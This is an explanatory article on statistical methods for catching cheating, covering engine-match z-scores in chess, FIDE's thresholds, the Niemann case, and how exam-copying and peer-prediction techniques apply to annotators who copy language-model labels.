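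Screening can also show that a complaint is weak. An engine changes its preferred move as it searches, so a suspicious opponent who replays the game on a computer may count a match whenever the played move appears at the top, even briefly. The opponent may also pick a stretch of the game that happens to match well. The screening test instead uses fixed engine settings and, by default, every move from the 9th to the 60th. If the score is below 60, officials may dismiss the complaint unless they have more specific evidence.

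The full test then calculates expected matches for the positions the player faced. According to Regan, the most common outcome is that these positions were more forcing or clear-cut than usual, and a player who scored above 65 in screening often turns out to be completely normal.

In a simplified example, 100 typical moves by a player rated about 2100 might include 20 obvious positions, where the player has a 0.9 probability of matching the engine's move, and 80 harder ones, where the probability is 0.4. The expected number of matches is then 18 + 32 = 50. If the player matches 65 times, the screening score, which is based on matches alone, is 65, and the total is about 3 standard deviations above expectation (a z-score of about 3). If the player's games instead contained 40 obvious positions and 60 harder ones, the expected number would be 36 + 24 = 60, with a standard deviation of about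 4.2. The screening score would still be 65, but the z-score would fall to about 1.2.

### What counts as enough

FIDE sets a lower threshold when there is other evidence against a player:

| z-score | How often honest players reach it | Role under FIDE's rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 1 in 161 | Supports other evidence |
| 4.25 | 1 in almost 100,000 | Enough alone in online chess |
| 5.00 | 1 in almost 3.5 million | Enough alone in chess played in person |

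A score above the relevant stand-alone threshold creates a presumption of cheating, which the player must then rebut in disciplinary proceedings. The threshold is lower online because cheating is much more common there. FIDE aims for 99% to 99.9% confidence in a verdict, which it regards as meeting the "comfortable satisfaction" standard of the Court of Arbitration for Sport.

These requirements are far stricter than the usual standards of statistical significance. A z-score of 2 would count as a finding in many scientific papers, but Regan points out that a tournament with 22 games in progress will produce about one by chance. The player in the 200-move example needed 130 matches to reach a z-score of 2.5, and would need about 150 to reach 5 after the correction for dependent moves. That is a match rate of 75%, compared with the 55% the model predicts.

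The other evidence might be a phone found on the player. Online platforms can also record mouse clicks, window changes and the time spent on each move, and convert unusual behaviour into a second z-score. If the two scores are independent and deserve equal weight, Regan combines them as (z_1 + z_2) / √2. Two scores of 3.5, neither sufficient alone, then give 4.95.

### The Niemann case

On 4 September 2022 Magnus Carlsen, the world champion, lost to Hans Niemann at the Sinquefield Cup in St Louis. He withdrew from the tournament and insinuated that Niemann had cheated. FIDE's *Decision on the Magnus Carlsen / Hans Niemann case* reports that Niemann admitted cheating in unrated online games as a teenager but denied ever cheating in person.

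Regan found no statistical evidence of cheating in Niemann's games from the Sinquefield Cup and 13 of his in-person tournaments over the previous three years, according to the Chess.com article *Carlsen Not Guilty On 3/4 Counts In Niemann Ruling*. FIDE's investigators also found no evidence of in-person cheating. Regan estimated, however, that Niemann had cheated in 32 to 55 online games, and Chess.com had concluded from its own investigation that the number was likely above 100.

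The result also depends on which games are examined. In September 2022, ChessBase reported that Regan had examined two years of Niemann's games, including online ones, and found no reason to suspect him. That finding is compatible with the later estimate if the cheating happened before those two years.

The in-person result makes regular engine help unlikely, but it can't exclude help on a rare critical move. According to ChessBase's *FIDE Ethics Commission fines Carlsen 10,000 euros*, the ethics commission accepted Carlsen's argument that statistics are very unlikely to detect cheating on a single move at this level. In the 200-move example, one extra match on a move with a probability of 0.3 adds only 0.7 to the surplus and 0.1 to the z-score. The commission found Carlsen's suspicions reasonable because of Niemann's admission and Chess.com's report, but fined Carlsen for withdrawing without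 a valid reason.

### What the method needs

To use this test outside chess, an investigator would need a reference engine stronger than the people under suspicion, many scored decisions, a known skill level for each person and a large corpus of honest work.

The reference engine should be stronger than the player being checked. A weaker one would score some of the player's best moves as mistakes, and a cheat using an engine stronger than the reference might not match it unusually often. Regan and Haworth's original model came close to this problem. They estimated that their engine, at the settings they used, played at about 2650 to 2700, no better than the strongest players in their data. Stockfish 16, a leading engine, is rated about 3540, more than 700 points above almost every human player, so its values are a good guide to which moves are better.

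Regan and Haworth argued that the approach should transfer to other decisions where an authority can assign a value to every option. *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds* (Regan, 2025) compares chess with multiple-choice tests that give partial credit for reasonable answers. The comparison depends on these values because without them the model has no measure of how hard a question is.

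**The test needs many scored decisions.** Regan is comfortable with 50 moves for the full test and prefers 100, usually about four games, for screening. In a small sample, even extensive cheating can fall short of the stand-alone threshold. In 2012 Cyril Marzolo confessed to cheating on most moves in four of the games that the French grandmaster Sébastien Feller played at the 2010 Chess Olympiad. On the 71 moves that Regan tested from those games, Feller matched the engine 71.8% of the time, compared with an expected 60.1%, which gives a z-score of 2.18. A z-score of 5 would have required a match rate of about 87%. The size of his mistakes gave a higher z-score, 3.37, possibly because Marzolo used a different engine from Regan's, as was rumoured. Regan also knew which games to test, and in the other five Feller matched the engine less often than the model predicted.

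Detecting engine help depends on knowing a player's skill level, and an outdated rating makes honest improvement look like cheating. During the COVID-19 pandemic, official ratings stood still while many young players improved quickly online. To correct for this, Regan added estimated gains for each month without an update, about 25 points for children under 12 and 15 for most teenagers, with smaller gains at higher ratings. These adjustments often affected more than half the entrants in large open tournaments.

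An error in a player's rating distorts the z-score more as the number of moves grows. Suppose a rating is about 130 points too low, which makes the expected match rate about 2 percentage points too low. Over 200 moves, an honest player would have 4 more matches than expected, which adds about 0.6 to the z-score. Over 10,000 moves, the excess would be 200 matches, but the standard deviation would be only about 50, so the z-score would be about 4. Regan warns of this problem for people who play more than 300 online games in half a year, far more than the 4 to 16 games in his validation trials.

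To model normal human play, Regan trained the full test on all available in-person games at slow time limits from 2010 to 2019 between players with similar ratings, and he was retraining it in 2025. Some of those players may have cheated, but he estimates the rate of in-person cheating at only 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000, too low to distort the averages much.

Fast chess was harder to calibrate. When the pandemic moved major tournaments online, where games are quicker, Regan had too few reliable in-person fast games across skill levels. He did have good data from the elite World Rapid and Blitz Championships, and measured a drop in quality equivalent to about 240 rating points in rapid games and 575 in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes. He assumed that weaker players lose about as many points. If they don't, the test uses the wrong honest match rate for every amateur who plays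 at those speeds.

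## How much help escapes the chess test

Regan's test works well against players who follow an engine throughout a game. In a letter that ChessBase printed with McClain's article *Professor builds better program to detect cheating in chess* (2012), Regan wrote that numerous players had cheated on essentially every move and that this shows up in the analysis, while help with a single move does not. ChessBase illustrates how much one move can matter with a 1996 game between Garry Kasparov and Viswanathan Anand. Kasparov thought for a long time about a tempting pawn move but could not make it work. The game ended in a draw, and his helpers told him immediately afterward that the move would have won, so a signal meaning only "yes" during the game could have changed the result.

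### One or two moves per game

Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, measured what a few engine moves are worth. Both players were copies of the engine Stockfish, set to play like a person rated 1500. White could also take a limited number of moves from Stockfish at full strength, rated 3190. Each result is an average over a million games, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5:

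| Help for White | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.51 |
| One move, randomly timed | 0.51 |
| Five moves, randomly timed | 0.59 |
| One move, well timed | 0.71 |
| Two moves, well timed | 0.82 |

Going from 0.51 to 0.71 is like gaining about 150 Elo points. Five randomly timed engine moves gained less than half as much as one well-timed move, although they left five times as many engine moves in the game record.

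People would probably gain less, because they often waste a good position. Keren compared the engine games with games between people rated 1500 to 1520 on the website Lichess. From positions at move 30 with an expected score of 0.75, the engines averaged 0.81 and the people 0.64. Keren therefore roughly estimates that a human player with one well-timed engine move would average 0.63, a gain of about 85 rating points. Strong players waste fewer advantages. For some of them, engine advice on a move or two at a critical moment is enough to win, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A top expert on chess cheating explains how AI has transformed human play* (2022).

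The z-score depends mainly on how many moves the engine supplied, whatever those moves were worth. Suppose each game has 40 tested moves, and the engine supplies k moves that the player would have found only 20% of the time. Each of them adds 0.8 to the surplus of matches. If the other moves have about an even chance of matching, the standard deviation over g games is √(10g), so on average:

z ≈ 0.8kg / √(10g) ≈ 0.25 × k × √g

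The number of games needed to reach a given z-score therefore falls with the square of the number of aided moves:

| Aided moves per game | Games to reach 2.5 | Games to reach 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 390 |
| 2 | 24 | 98 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 |
| 8 | 2 | 6 |

In a tournament of nine games, a player who gets engine help on one move per game would average a z-score of about 0.8, and a player who gets help on two would average about 1.5. Neither score is unusual for an honest player. The other measure in Regan's test, the average size of mistakes, may change more if the engine prevented a serious blunder, but one move in 40 is a small part of that average too.

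Collecting hundreds of games doesn't solve the problem. One aided move per game raises the match rate by 0.8 in 40, or 2 percentage points. A rating about 130 points too low has the same effect, so the test can't distinguish the two. The cheat's results would also improve, by perhaps 85 to 150 rating points if Keren's figures apply. An official would see better moves and better results, just as they would if the player had improved at chess.

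A player can thus gain a lot from engine help at a few critical moments and leave little statistical trace, because the trace depends mostly on how often the player gets help. We can't tell from proven cases how common such help is, since statistics mostly expose players who used an engine a lot.

### When the good moves come

Adding up matches also discards information about where they occurred. Suppose an honest player has a 0.9 probability of matching the engine in each of 10 easy positions and a 0.2 probability in each of 10 hard ones. The expected number of matches is 9 + 2 = 11. A player who matches in 4 easy positions and 7 hard ones also has 11 matches, and so a z-score of 0. But an honest player would match in 7 or more of the hard positions less than once in 1,000 attempts.

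Turk and Polson (2026) prove in *Chess Signatures of Play* that, in general, redistributing good and bad moves among the same positions leaves the number of matches, the expected number and the z-score unchanged. To exploit this, a cheat would have to play worse than usual in easy positions to offset the engine's moves in hard ones. A player who adds engine moves to otherwise normal play raises the number of matches.

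Turk and Polson propose a measure of whether accuracy rises just after positions become hard. If q_t is the quality of a player's move on turn t, and c_t is the difficulty of the position, the measure for a whole game is approximately:

A = ½ Σ q_t (c_{t−1} − c_{t+1})

For example, suppose every position has a difficulty of 0.2 except one, which has a difficulty of 0.9. The quality of the move one turn after the hard position gets a weight of ½(0.9 − 0.2), or +0.35, and the quality of the move one turn before it gets −0.35. Honest players tend to do worse in hard positions, but their accuracy doesn't consistently rise or fall just afterwards, so A averages about zero over many games.

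However, the weight for the hard position itself is ½(0.2 − 0.2), or zero. Turk and Polson assume that engine-quality moves appear one turn after the difficulty rises, and they built this delay into their simulated cheating. But a real player who consults an engine about a hard position would normally play the engine's move in that position, so the measure may miss much of the help it is meant to detect. Tests on real games with known engine help could settle this, but Turk and Polson used only simulated data.

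In those simulations, the new measure and the totals each detected what the other missed. These are the AUCs for telling a single aided game from an honest one:

| Simulated cheating | Totals only | Order only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little help on every move | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Totals unchanged, good moves shifted | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Turk and Polson accordingly recommend adding their measure to Regan's model and keeping both.

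### Many players and many games

Even with an accurate model, some honest players will get high z-scores if officials test enough of them. In the blog post *Littlewood's Law* (2013), Regan estimated that *The Week in Chess*, an online roundup of major tournaments, covered about 1,000 performances by individual players each week. If all of them were honest, high scores would still appear regularly:

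| z-score | Chance for one honest performance | Expected frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 1 in 1,000 | Every week |
| 4.0 | 1 in 31,600 | Every 7 months |
| 4.5 | 1 in almost 300,000 | Every 6 years |
| 5.0 | 1 in almost 3.5 million | Every 60 years |

Regan proposed a threshold of 5 for this reason. In the article for tournament officials, Regan wrote that FIDE's prize-giving events produce close to 100,000 performances a year, so about three honest performances a year would score 4 or more. Online chess is far larger. If a platform tested a million honest players, about ten would exceed 4.25, the score that FIDE treats as sufficient on its own in online games.

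The problem also arises within a single event or career. *How to Catch a Chess Cheater*, Goldowsky's magazine profile of Regan, reports that a tournament with a thousand honest players will very probably include one with a z-score of at least 3. If scores follow a bell curve, the chance is about 74%. A professional who plays 150 tournaments over 25 years has a 78% chance of at least one performance good enough to be expected only once in 100 tournaments.

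Officials can't avoid this by testing only the players who arouse suspicion. Players who match the engine unusually often also tend to win unusually often, so the player under suspicion is likely to be one who had a lucky weekend. Regan therefore adjusts the odds to account for everyone else officials could have tested, including players at other events that month or year. Suspicion based on a phone found in a player's pocket is different, because lucky play doesn't make finding a phone more likely.

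The same mistake is easy to make with winning streaks. As Turk and Polson recount, the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura scored 45.5 points in 46 online blitz games in 2023, and Vladimir Kramnik publicly suggested that this was too improbable to be honest. Chess.com produced nearly 2,000 reports on Nakamura's games and found no cheating. Nakamura is far stronger than most of his online opponents and plays so many games that a long streak has many chances to occur. Someone who calculates the odds of those 46 games only after noticing the streak ignores all the other games he played.

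Historical games show more directly how engine-like honest play can look. Barnes and Hernandez-Castro (2015), in *On the limits of engine analysis for cheating detection in chess*, searched games in which they were confident nobody had cheated. *Automatic detection of cheating* (2015), a chess blogger's account of their paper, says they started with about 120,000 games, all played by 2005 and more than half by 1950, and narrowed these to 250 for deep analysis. In one game from 1889, Max Weiss played 26 engine-perfect moves in a row after the opening. Paul Morphy, the leading player of the 1850s, played ten in a row in an 1857 game.

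Such runs are less surprising in a collection of that size. If a player has a 0.7 chance of playing a perfect move each time, a run of 26 happens about once in 11,000 attempts, so 120,000 long games could contain several. Barnes and Hernandez-Castro conclude that moves from a single game are generally unsafe evidence of cheating. This is a stronger objection to informal accusations than to Regan's full test, which usually combines several games.

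They also found that an engine running on several processor threads can produce different match figures each time, even with identical settings. Investigators who want others to be able to check their results must therefore run the engine on a single thread.

### A running product of evidence

Tournament officials may want to check a player after every game, but each check is another chance for a false alarm. If they test 60 games separately, each with a 1% false positive rate, an honest player has a 45% chance of being flagged at least once. Turk and Polson propose an e-process, a running product of evidence that officials can check as often as they like.

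The product starts at 1. After each game, the method calculates a p-value, which is how often an honest game by that player would look at least as unusual as this one. A formula turns the p-value into a factor that multiplies the product. An ordinary game with a p-value of 0.5 gives a factor of 0.64, while a game with a p-value of 0.01 gives 4.45. The formula keeps the average factor for honest games at or below 1.

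The e-process works like a bet against the player's honesty. A gambler starts with one dollar and stakes everything on each game, at odds that never favour the gambler if the player is honest. Suppose the gambler plans to stop on reaching $100. If that happened with more than 1% of honest players, the gambler would finish with more than a dollar on average, which is impossible at those odds. Ville's inequality states the general result: the probability that an honest player's product ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the monitoring lasts. To falsely flag at most 1% of honest players, officials would act when the product reached 100.

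In one simulated match, two games out of ten supplied nearly all the evidence. After three games of heavily aided play, the product was 2.55. Honest play would produce a game like the fourth about once in 1,000 games, and that game raised the product to 45. Five fairly ordinary games then reduced it to 9.7, and another one-in-1,000 game raised it to 173.

Turk and Polson simulated 400 matches at each level of help, with up to 60 games per match and a threshold of 100. The levels are points on a scale from 0 for honest play to 1 for fully aided play:

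| Level of help | Matches flagged | Median games before a flag |
|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 0% | – |
| Subtle (0.15) | 0.8% | – |
| Mild (0.30) | 2.5% | – |
| Moderate (0.50) | 46% | 27 |
| Heavy (0.70) | 98% | 14 |

With no false flags in 400 honest matches, the true false-flag rate is probably below 0.75%. But these figures come from simulated games, each a sequence of 40 random values for difficulty and move quality, and the aided games contained exactly the delay that the new measure is designed to detect. The results show that the mathematics works when its assumptions hold, but detection rates in real games could be much lower.

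The false-flag guarantee also depends on an accurate description of the player's honest games. The simulation used 800 of them as a reference, and the results were fairly stable with 400. Few people have that many recent games known to be honest. Turk and Polson suggest using Regan's model to generate the honest reference instead, which would bring back that model's dependence on an accurate rating.

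The 1% applies to each player separately, so officials who monitored 1,000 honest players with a threshold of 100 could expect up to ten false flags. To keep the chance of even one false flag at 1%, they would have to raise the threshold to 100,000. If evidence grew as fast as it did under heavy help, reaching that threshold would take about 37 games instead of 15.

Turk and Polson also directly varied the number of aided moves per game. Over matches of 40 games of 40 moves each, the method flagged almost nobody who had help on five or fewer moves per game. It flagged 15% of players with eight aided moves, 79% of those with twelve and all of those with twenty. The detection threshold is therefore between a fifth and a third of the moves.

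Their claim that this quantifies the limits of any method based on move quality goes too far. By the earlier calculation, a player who got eight moves per game from an engine and otherwise played normally would reach a z-score of 5 in about six games. But neither method is much use for detecting the one or two well-timed moves per game that Keren studied. Turk and Polson themselves warn that a product below the threshold is not evidence of innocence.

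## Testing labels and multiple-choice answers for copied AI output

A company that buys labels can apply the chess test with few changes. A language model's answers to the same items take the place of the engine's moves. Regan and Biswas, in *Psychometric Modeling of Decision Making Via Game Play*, stated the chess model in general terms that cover this case. A person faces a series of items, each with a fixed list of options, and an authority gives every option a value that the person can't see. The parts correspond as follows:

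| Chess | Labelling |
|---|---|
| Position | Item, such as a comment or a pair of responses |
| Legal moves | Answer options |
| Engine | Reference model |
| Engine's value for each move | No equivalent in matters of taste |
| Elo rating | Annotator's record of agreement with the reference model |
| Games by honest players | Labels that people gave unaided |

The biggest difference from chess is the lack of an engine's values, which show how hard each position is. A language model can't reliably show which of two jokes is funnier. The investigator can use the model only as the suspected source of the answers, and has to estimate from other people's labels how often honest answers would match the model's.

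The record is also harder to obtain than a chess rating, because players earn their official ratings mostly in supervised games and annotators usually work at home. If an annotator has copied from the first day, their record already shows a very high rate of matches with the model, so the test would not flag more matches as unusual. A usable record has to come from work that the company supervised.

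### An annotator with 180 labels

Suppose an annotator labels 180 pairs of responses, and honest annotators match the reference model on 65% of them. Someone who copies matches on 90%, because chatbots vary their answers from one run to the next. An honest annotator would be expected to match 117 times, with a standard deviation of √(180 × 0.65 × 0.35), or 6.4. The average results for different amounts of copying are:

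| Share of items copied | Matches out of 180 | z-score | Labels needed for a z-score of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 162 | 7.0 | about 90 |
| Half | 139.5 | 3.5 | about 360 |
| A fifth | 126 | 1.4 | about 2,300 |

The test easily detects an annotator who copies every item. But copying only a fifth of the items raises the match rate from 65% to just 70%, and it would take about 13 batches of this size for the z-score to reach 5.

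These figures assume that every honest annotator has the same match rate, which is unrealistic. Suppose instead that honest match rates average 65%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between annotators. The standard deviation of the match count then rises from 6.4 to about 11, and the z-score for copying everything falls from 7.0 to 4.1. Collecting more labels no longer helps much in detecting partial copying. Copying a fifth of the items raises an annotator's match rate by an average of 5 points. Many honest annotators are that far above the mean, so the average z-score for this much copying can't exceed 1, however many labels the company collects.

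A personal record would solve this if it were accurate enough, but a match rate measured on 200 supervised labels has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points, which is too large to reliably distinguish 65% from 70%. Getting it down to 1 point would take about 2,300 supervised labels, and few companies would pay for that many just to check the unsupervised ones.

### Honest people who agree with the model

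Current models agree with careful people about as often as careful people agree with one another. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated yes-or-no classification tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a text concerned taxes. The three, all PhD students, independently labelled 100 texts for each task. Thirteen language models labelled the same texts from the same instructions.

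They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most with each other, their average alpha was 0.61, and 12 of the 13 models (all but Mistral 7B, a small model from 2024) scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against the students. On the other seven tasks, the students averaged 0.28 and the same 12 models scored between 0.29 and 0.44.

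This similarity arises partly because models are trained on human preference labels, so a well-trained model will often give the same answer as an honest annotator. If honest annotators in the example matched the model 80% of the time instead of 65%, while copiers still matched it 90% of the time, the z-score for an annotator who copied all 180 labels would fall from 7.0 to 3.4.

Nakamura and colleagues also had 165 crowd workers label 20 texts each, with copying and pasting disabled. These workers agreed with the three students much less than the models did. If a company used the average crowd worker to estimate how often honest labels match a model's, its most careful workers would therefore seem to match the model suspiciously often, and the company might dismiss them.

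How often an honest annotator matches a model also depends on the mix of items, as it depends on the mix of positions in chess. On the seven tasks with higher agreement, the models matched the third student about 89% of the time when the other two agreed about a text, but only 66% of the time when they disagreed. At those rates, an honest annotator with 140 clear texts and 40 ambiguous ones would match a model on about 84% of them, while one with 40 clear texts and 140 ambiguous ones would match on 71%. That 13-point difference between two honest annotators is more than half the gap between honest work and complete copying in the example.

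An investigator could correct for this by having several models label every item. On the same seven tasks, the 13 models disagreed with one another more than three times as much on texts that divided the students as on texts that didn't. Disagreement among models could therefore help show which items are hard, as an engine's values do in chess. Nakamura and colleagues propose using it to find unclear instructions, but nobody seems to have used it in a test for copying.

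Changing the instructions also changes the honest match rate. When the team wrote clearer rules for one task, alpha among the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and the students also agreed more with most of the recent models. A match rate that a company measured before improving its guidelines would be too low afterwards.

The investigator also rarely knows which model the annotator used. If the annotator copied everything from a chatbot that agrees with the reference model on 75% of items, the z-score in the original example would be 2.8 instead of 7.0. Trying several reference models raises the false positive rate, as repeated checks do in chess cheating detection. Thirteen independent tests, each with a 1% false positive rate, would flag 12% of honest annotators at least once, though the real figure would be lower because models often give the same answers. Exam investigators face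 the same problem when a suspect could have copied from several neighbours. *Defining error rates and power for detecting answer copying* (Wollack et al., 2001) describes a way to keep the overall false positive rate constant for each test taker. The simplest such correction divides the permitted rate by the number of comparisons, which makes copying harder to detect.

### Shared mistakes

Exam researchers have developed many statistics for detecting answers copied from another test taker. One of the most widely used is Wollack's ω (omega), published in 1997. As Sunbul and Yormaz (2018), in *Investigating the Performance of Omega Index According to Item Parameters*, explain, it compares a suspected copier with a suspected source:

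ω = (matching answers − ΣP_i) / √ΣP_i(1 − P_i)

Here P_i is the probability that someone of the suspect's ability would choose the source's answer to question i without copying. The formula has the same form as the chess z-score, but it needs no engine. The probabilities come from a model fitted to the answers of many test takers, called the nominal response model. It gives each option k on a question an intercept ζ_k and a slope λ_k, so that a person of ability θ chooses the option with probability:

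P(k) = exp(ζ_k + λ_kθ) / Σ exp(ζ_j + λ_jθ), where the sum covers all the options

The model assigns a probability to every option, right or wrong, so the source's answers don't have to be correct. In a labelling project, the reference model could serve as the source, and other annotators' labels could supply the probabilities.

Shared mistakes are much stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers. Suppose an honest person answers a four-option question correctly 80% of the time and chooses each wrong option about 6.7% of the time, while someone who copies always gives the source's answer. If a person and the source both give the right answer, the odds of copying rise by a factor of 1 / 0.8, or 1.25. If they both choose the same wrong option, the odds rise by a factor of 15. One shared mistake is therefore as strong evidence as about twelve shared correct answers, if the questions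 are independent.

*A statistical test for detecting answer copying on multiple-choice tests* (2004) goes further and counts only matching wrong answers, on the grounds that including correct ones would lead to improper statistical hypotheses. ω counts both but gives shared mistakes more weight. In the example, a shared mistake adds 0.93 to the surplus of matches, compared with 0.2 for a shared correct answer. For short tests, where the bell curve is only a rough approximation, van der Linden and Sotaridona (2006) derived the exact distribution of chance matches between two test takers.

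A mistake shared with a language model is weaker evidence of copying than these numbers suggest, because models and people tend to choose the same wrong answers. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) found a moderate correlation between the probabilities that models gave to wrong options and how often students chose them. If 15% of honest people would choose the model's wrong answer, sharing it raises the odds that someone copied by a factor of less than 7.

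Preference labels have no correct answers, but agreeing with the model when most people disagree with it is evidence of copying, much like sharing a mistake. Suppose a company finds 20 pairs of responses on which honest annotators agree with the reference model only 20% of the time, while copied labels agree 90% of the time. On average, an honest annotator would match the model on 4 pairs, with a standard deviation of 1.8, and someone who copied all 20 labels would match on 18. The copier's z-score would be 7.8, higher than the copier in the first example reached with 180 ordinary labels. An annotator who copied a random fifth of the items would need about 200 such pairs to reach a z-score of 5, compared with 2,300 ordinary ones. To find these pairs, the company would first have to collect reliable human labels, and the pairs become rarer as models' preferences become more like people's.

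### Why a strong model is a difficult source to detect

Sunbul and Yormaz simulated an 80-question exam in which the copier took 20 answers from another person. ω caught nearly all the copiers under most conditions when those 20 questions were hard, but its detection rate fell as low as zero when they were easy and clearly separated strong test takers from weak ones. Detection was worst when one able person copied from another, because both would have answered the easy questions correctly anyway and copying hardly changed the answer sheet. Most false positive rates were acceptable, but they reached 11% for some pairs of weaker test takers.

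A 2012 comparison that Sunbul and Yormaz review supports this. In it, ω and a similar index caught fewer than half the copiers who used a strong source, unless they copied at least 50% of its answers. With a very strong source, that threshold was 80%. A current language model answering factual questions is a very strong source. It makes few mistakes for the copier to share, and when it is right, the copier looks like someone who knows the subject.

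An investigator without a reference model can instead look for strange patterns of right and wrong answers. Person-fit statistics measure how far a person's answers depart from the usual pattern, in which people get the easy questions right and miss the hard ones. The simplest, G, counts the pairs of questions in which the person got the harder one right and the easier one wrong. On a five-question test, someone who gets only the three easiest right scores 0. Someone who gets only the three hardest right scores 6, because each of the two easier questions they missed forms a pair with each of the three harder ones they got right.

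Early chatbots often produced unusual patterns of right and wrong answers. According to Florida State University, ChatGPT sometimes got every easier question on a chemistry exam wrong and every hard one right. In *Identifying Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Use on Multiple-Choice, General Chemistry Exams* (2024), Sorenson and Hanson used such patterns to detect ChatGPT 3.5 with almost 100% accuracy.

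In *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses*, Strugatski and Alexandron (2024) tested three stronger chatbots, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They mixed 20 answer sheets from each chatbot with those of students who had taken a chemistry test or a university entrance exam. When 5% of the sheets came from a chatbot, all four person-fit statistics showed clear differences between the chatbot and the students. At 25%, most of the differences were no longer statistically significant.

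Part of this decline comes from the study's design. To reach 25%, Strugatski and Alexandron cut the number of students from 380 to 60, and a smaller sample makes any difference harder to establish. But the method itself also becomes less effective as cheating becomes more common, because it estimates each question's difficulty from the same answer sheets it is testing. When chatbots wrote many of those sheets, questions that are easy for chatbots start to count as easy. Even a significant difference between two groups doesn't show how many individual cheats a test would catch at an acceptable false positive rate.

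The same group repeated the exercise with newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues). When they pooled older and newer chatbots, they still found large differences between chatbots and students on particular questions. On one chemistry question, 24% of the chatbots' answers were correct, compared with 66% of the students'. On another, all of the chatbots' answers were correct, compared with 55% of the students'. But the newer models scored much higher overall than the older ones. Person-fit statistics can't flag someone who copies from a model that gets everything right, because a perfect answer sheet contains no easy question that the person missed and therefore has a G of 0.

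### Scoring agreement beyond the model

Ordinary quality checks don't catch copied AI output well. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) had participants label posts about well-being, and three in every 30 items were instructions to choose a particular label. A chatbot can follow such an instruction as easily as a person can. The researchers also banned AI, blocked known AI browser agents and flagged anyone who selected and copied a post's text, but none of these measures examines the labels themselves.

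Zhang and colleagues, who called a chatbot's answer a "cheap signal", developed a method that does. It builds on peer prediction, a family of techniques that score workers by comparing their answers with one another's when nobody knows the correct ones. To avoid rewarding copiers, the method counts only agreement that the company's own model labels can't explain. The procedure has five steps:

1. The company has a language model label the items and groups them by the model's answer.
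2. Within each group, it works out which pairs of answers go together. Answers h and l count as agreeing if two workers give them to the same item more often than chance would predict, which means that P(h and l) − P(h) × P(l) is positive. For yes-or-no labels, this usually means identical answers.
3. For each item a worker labelled, it randomly chooses another worker who labelled the same item. The first worker gains a point if the two agree.
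4. It then randomly chooses a different item from the same group that the second worker labelled. The first worker loses a point if their answer to the original item agrees with the second worker's answer to this one.
5. It averages the points within each group and combines the averages, weighting each group by its share of all items.

The fourth step removes the reward for copying. Suppose the company's model calls 100 comments toxic. Two honest workers both call 60 of them toxic and 20 acceptable. They disagree about the other 20, and each calls 10 of those toxic. They agree on 80% of the comments. Each calls 70% toxic overall, so their answers to two different comments would agree 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Each therefore earns 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22 points per comment.

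A worker who copies the model labels all 100 comments toxic. This worker agrees with an honest worker 70% of the time, both on the same comment and on different ones, and so scores 0.70 − 0.70 = 0. Two workers who both copy the model agree 100% of the time in both cases, so they also score 0. Simple agreement would have ranked these two above the honest pair.

Partial copying remains hard to detect. If a worker copies a randomly chosen fifth of these comments, the expected score falls by a fifth, from 0.22 to about 0.18. But chance alone would make an honest worker's score over 180 such comments vary by about 0.045, which is as large as the drop.

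### What the method assumes

The paper proves two results. The first covers "naive strategies", in which a worker answers some items honestly and copies or guesses on the rest, regardless of what the honest answer would have been. Honest work earns the highest expected score if, after accounting for the company's model labels, two honest workers' answers are more closely related than those of two copiers or of a copier and an honest worker.

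The second result covers any strategy, but it needs much stronger assumptions. The company's model labels must explain almost all of the relationship between a copier's answers and the truth, and between the answers of different copiers. Zhang and colleagues tested these assumptions and found they usually fail. Even when the company used the same model as the copiers, separate runs remained related in ways the company's own run didn't explain. One likely reason is that a model's answers are unstable on the same borderline items in every run.

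The second result also assumes that people and models agree only because both tend to choose the correct label. Nakamura and colleagues' results make this doubtful, since people and models have trouble with the same ambiguous texts.

This leaves out some common kinds of AI help. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a worker who forms an opinion, checks the model's answer and says "yes" if either is "yes". Anyone who asks a chatbot for a second opinion does something similar, though Zhang and colleagues regard such mixtures as complex and impractical. Copying only when unsure may well be the most natural way to use a chatbot, but the guarantee for naive strategies excludes it too, because the decision to copy then depends on the worker's own view of the item.

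### Tests with simulated cheats

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two existing datasets. In one, Mechanical Turk workers had judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic, with five workers per comment. The other contained 10,461 comparisons of two model responses, each labelled by four people from Prolific, two of them experts. The average annotator in the second dataset had labelled about 180 comparisons.

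Nobody knows which of the original workers cheated, so the team treated them all as honest and replaced some with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% of the workers were simulated cheaters who copied every answer from a language model. Other simulated cheaters guessed at random, or gave the majority's answer on 90% of items and guessed on the rest. The team then measured how well each method distinguished the simulated cheaters from the remaining workers.

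When the copiers used GPT-4, the new method had an AUC of 0.85 on the preference data, compared with 0.65 to 0.70 for four alternatives. In the worst tenth of trials, its AUC fell to 0.77 or below, while the alternatives fell to 0.45 or below, which is worse than guessing. Its advantage over the best alternative was much smaller on the other labels, such as toxicity, where it scored 0.91 against 0.89.

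The large advantage on preferences also depended on the model being copied. One alternative, an older technique known as EM, estimates the correct answers and each worker's error rates together. It did as well or better with every model except GPT-4:

| Model copied | Simple agreement | EM | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
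| Gemma 2 2B | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
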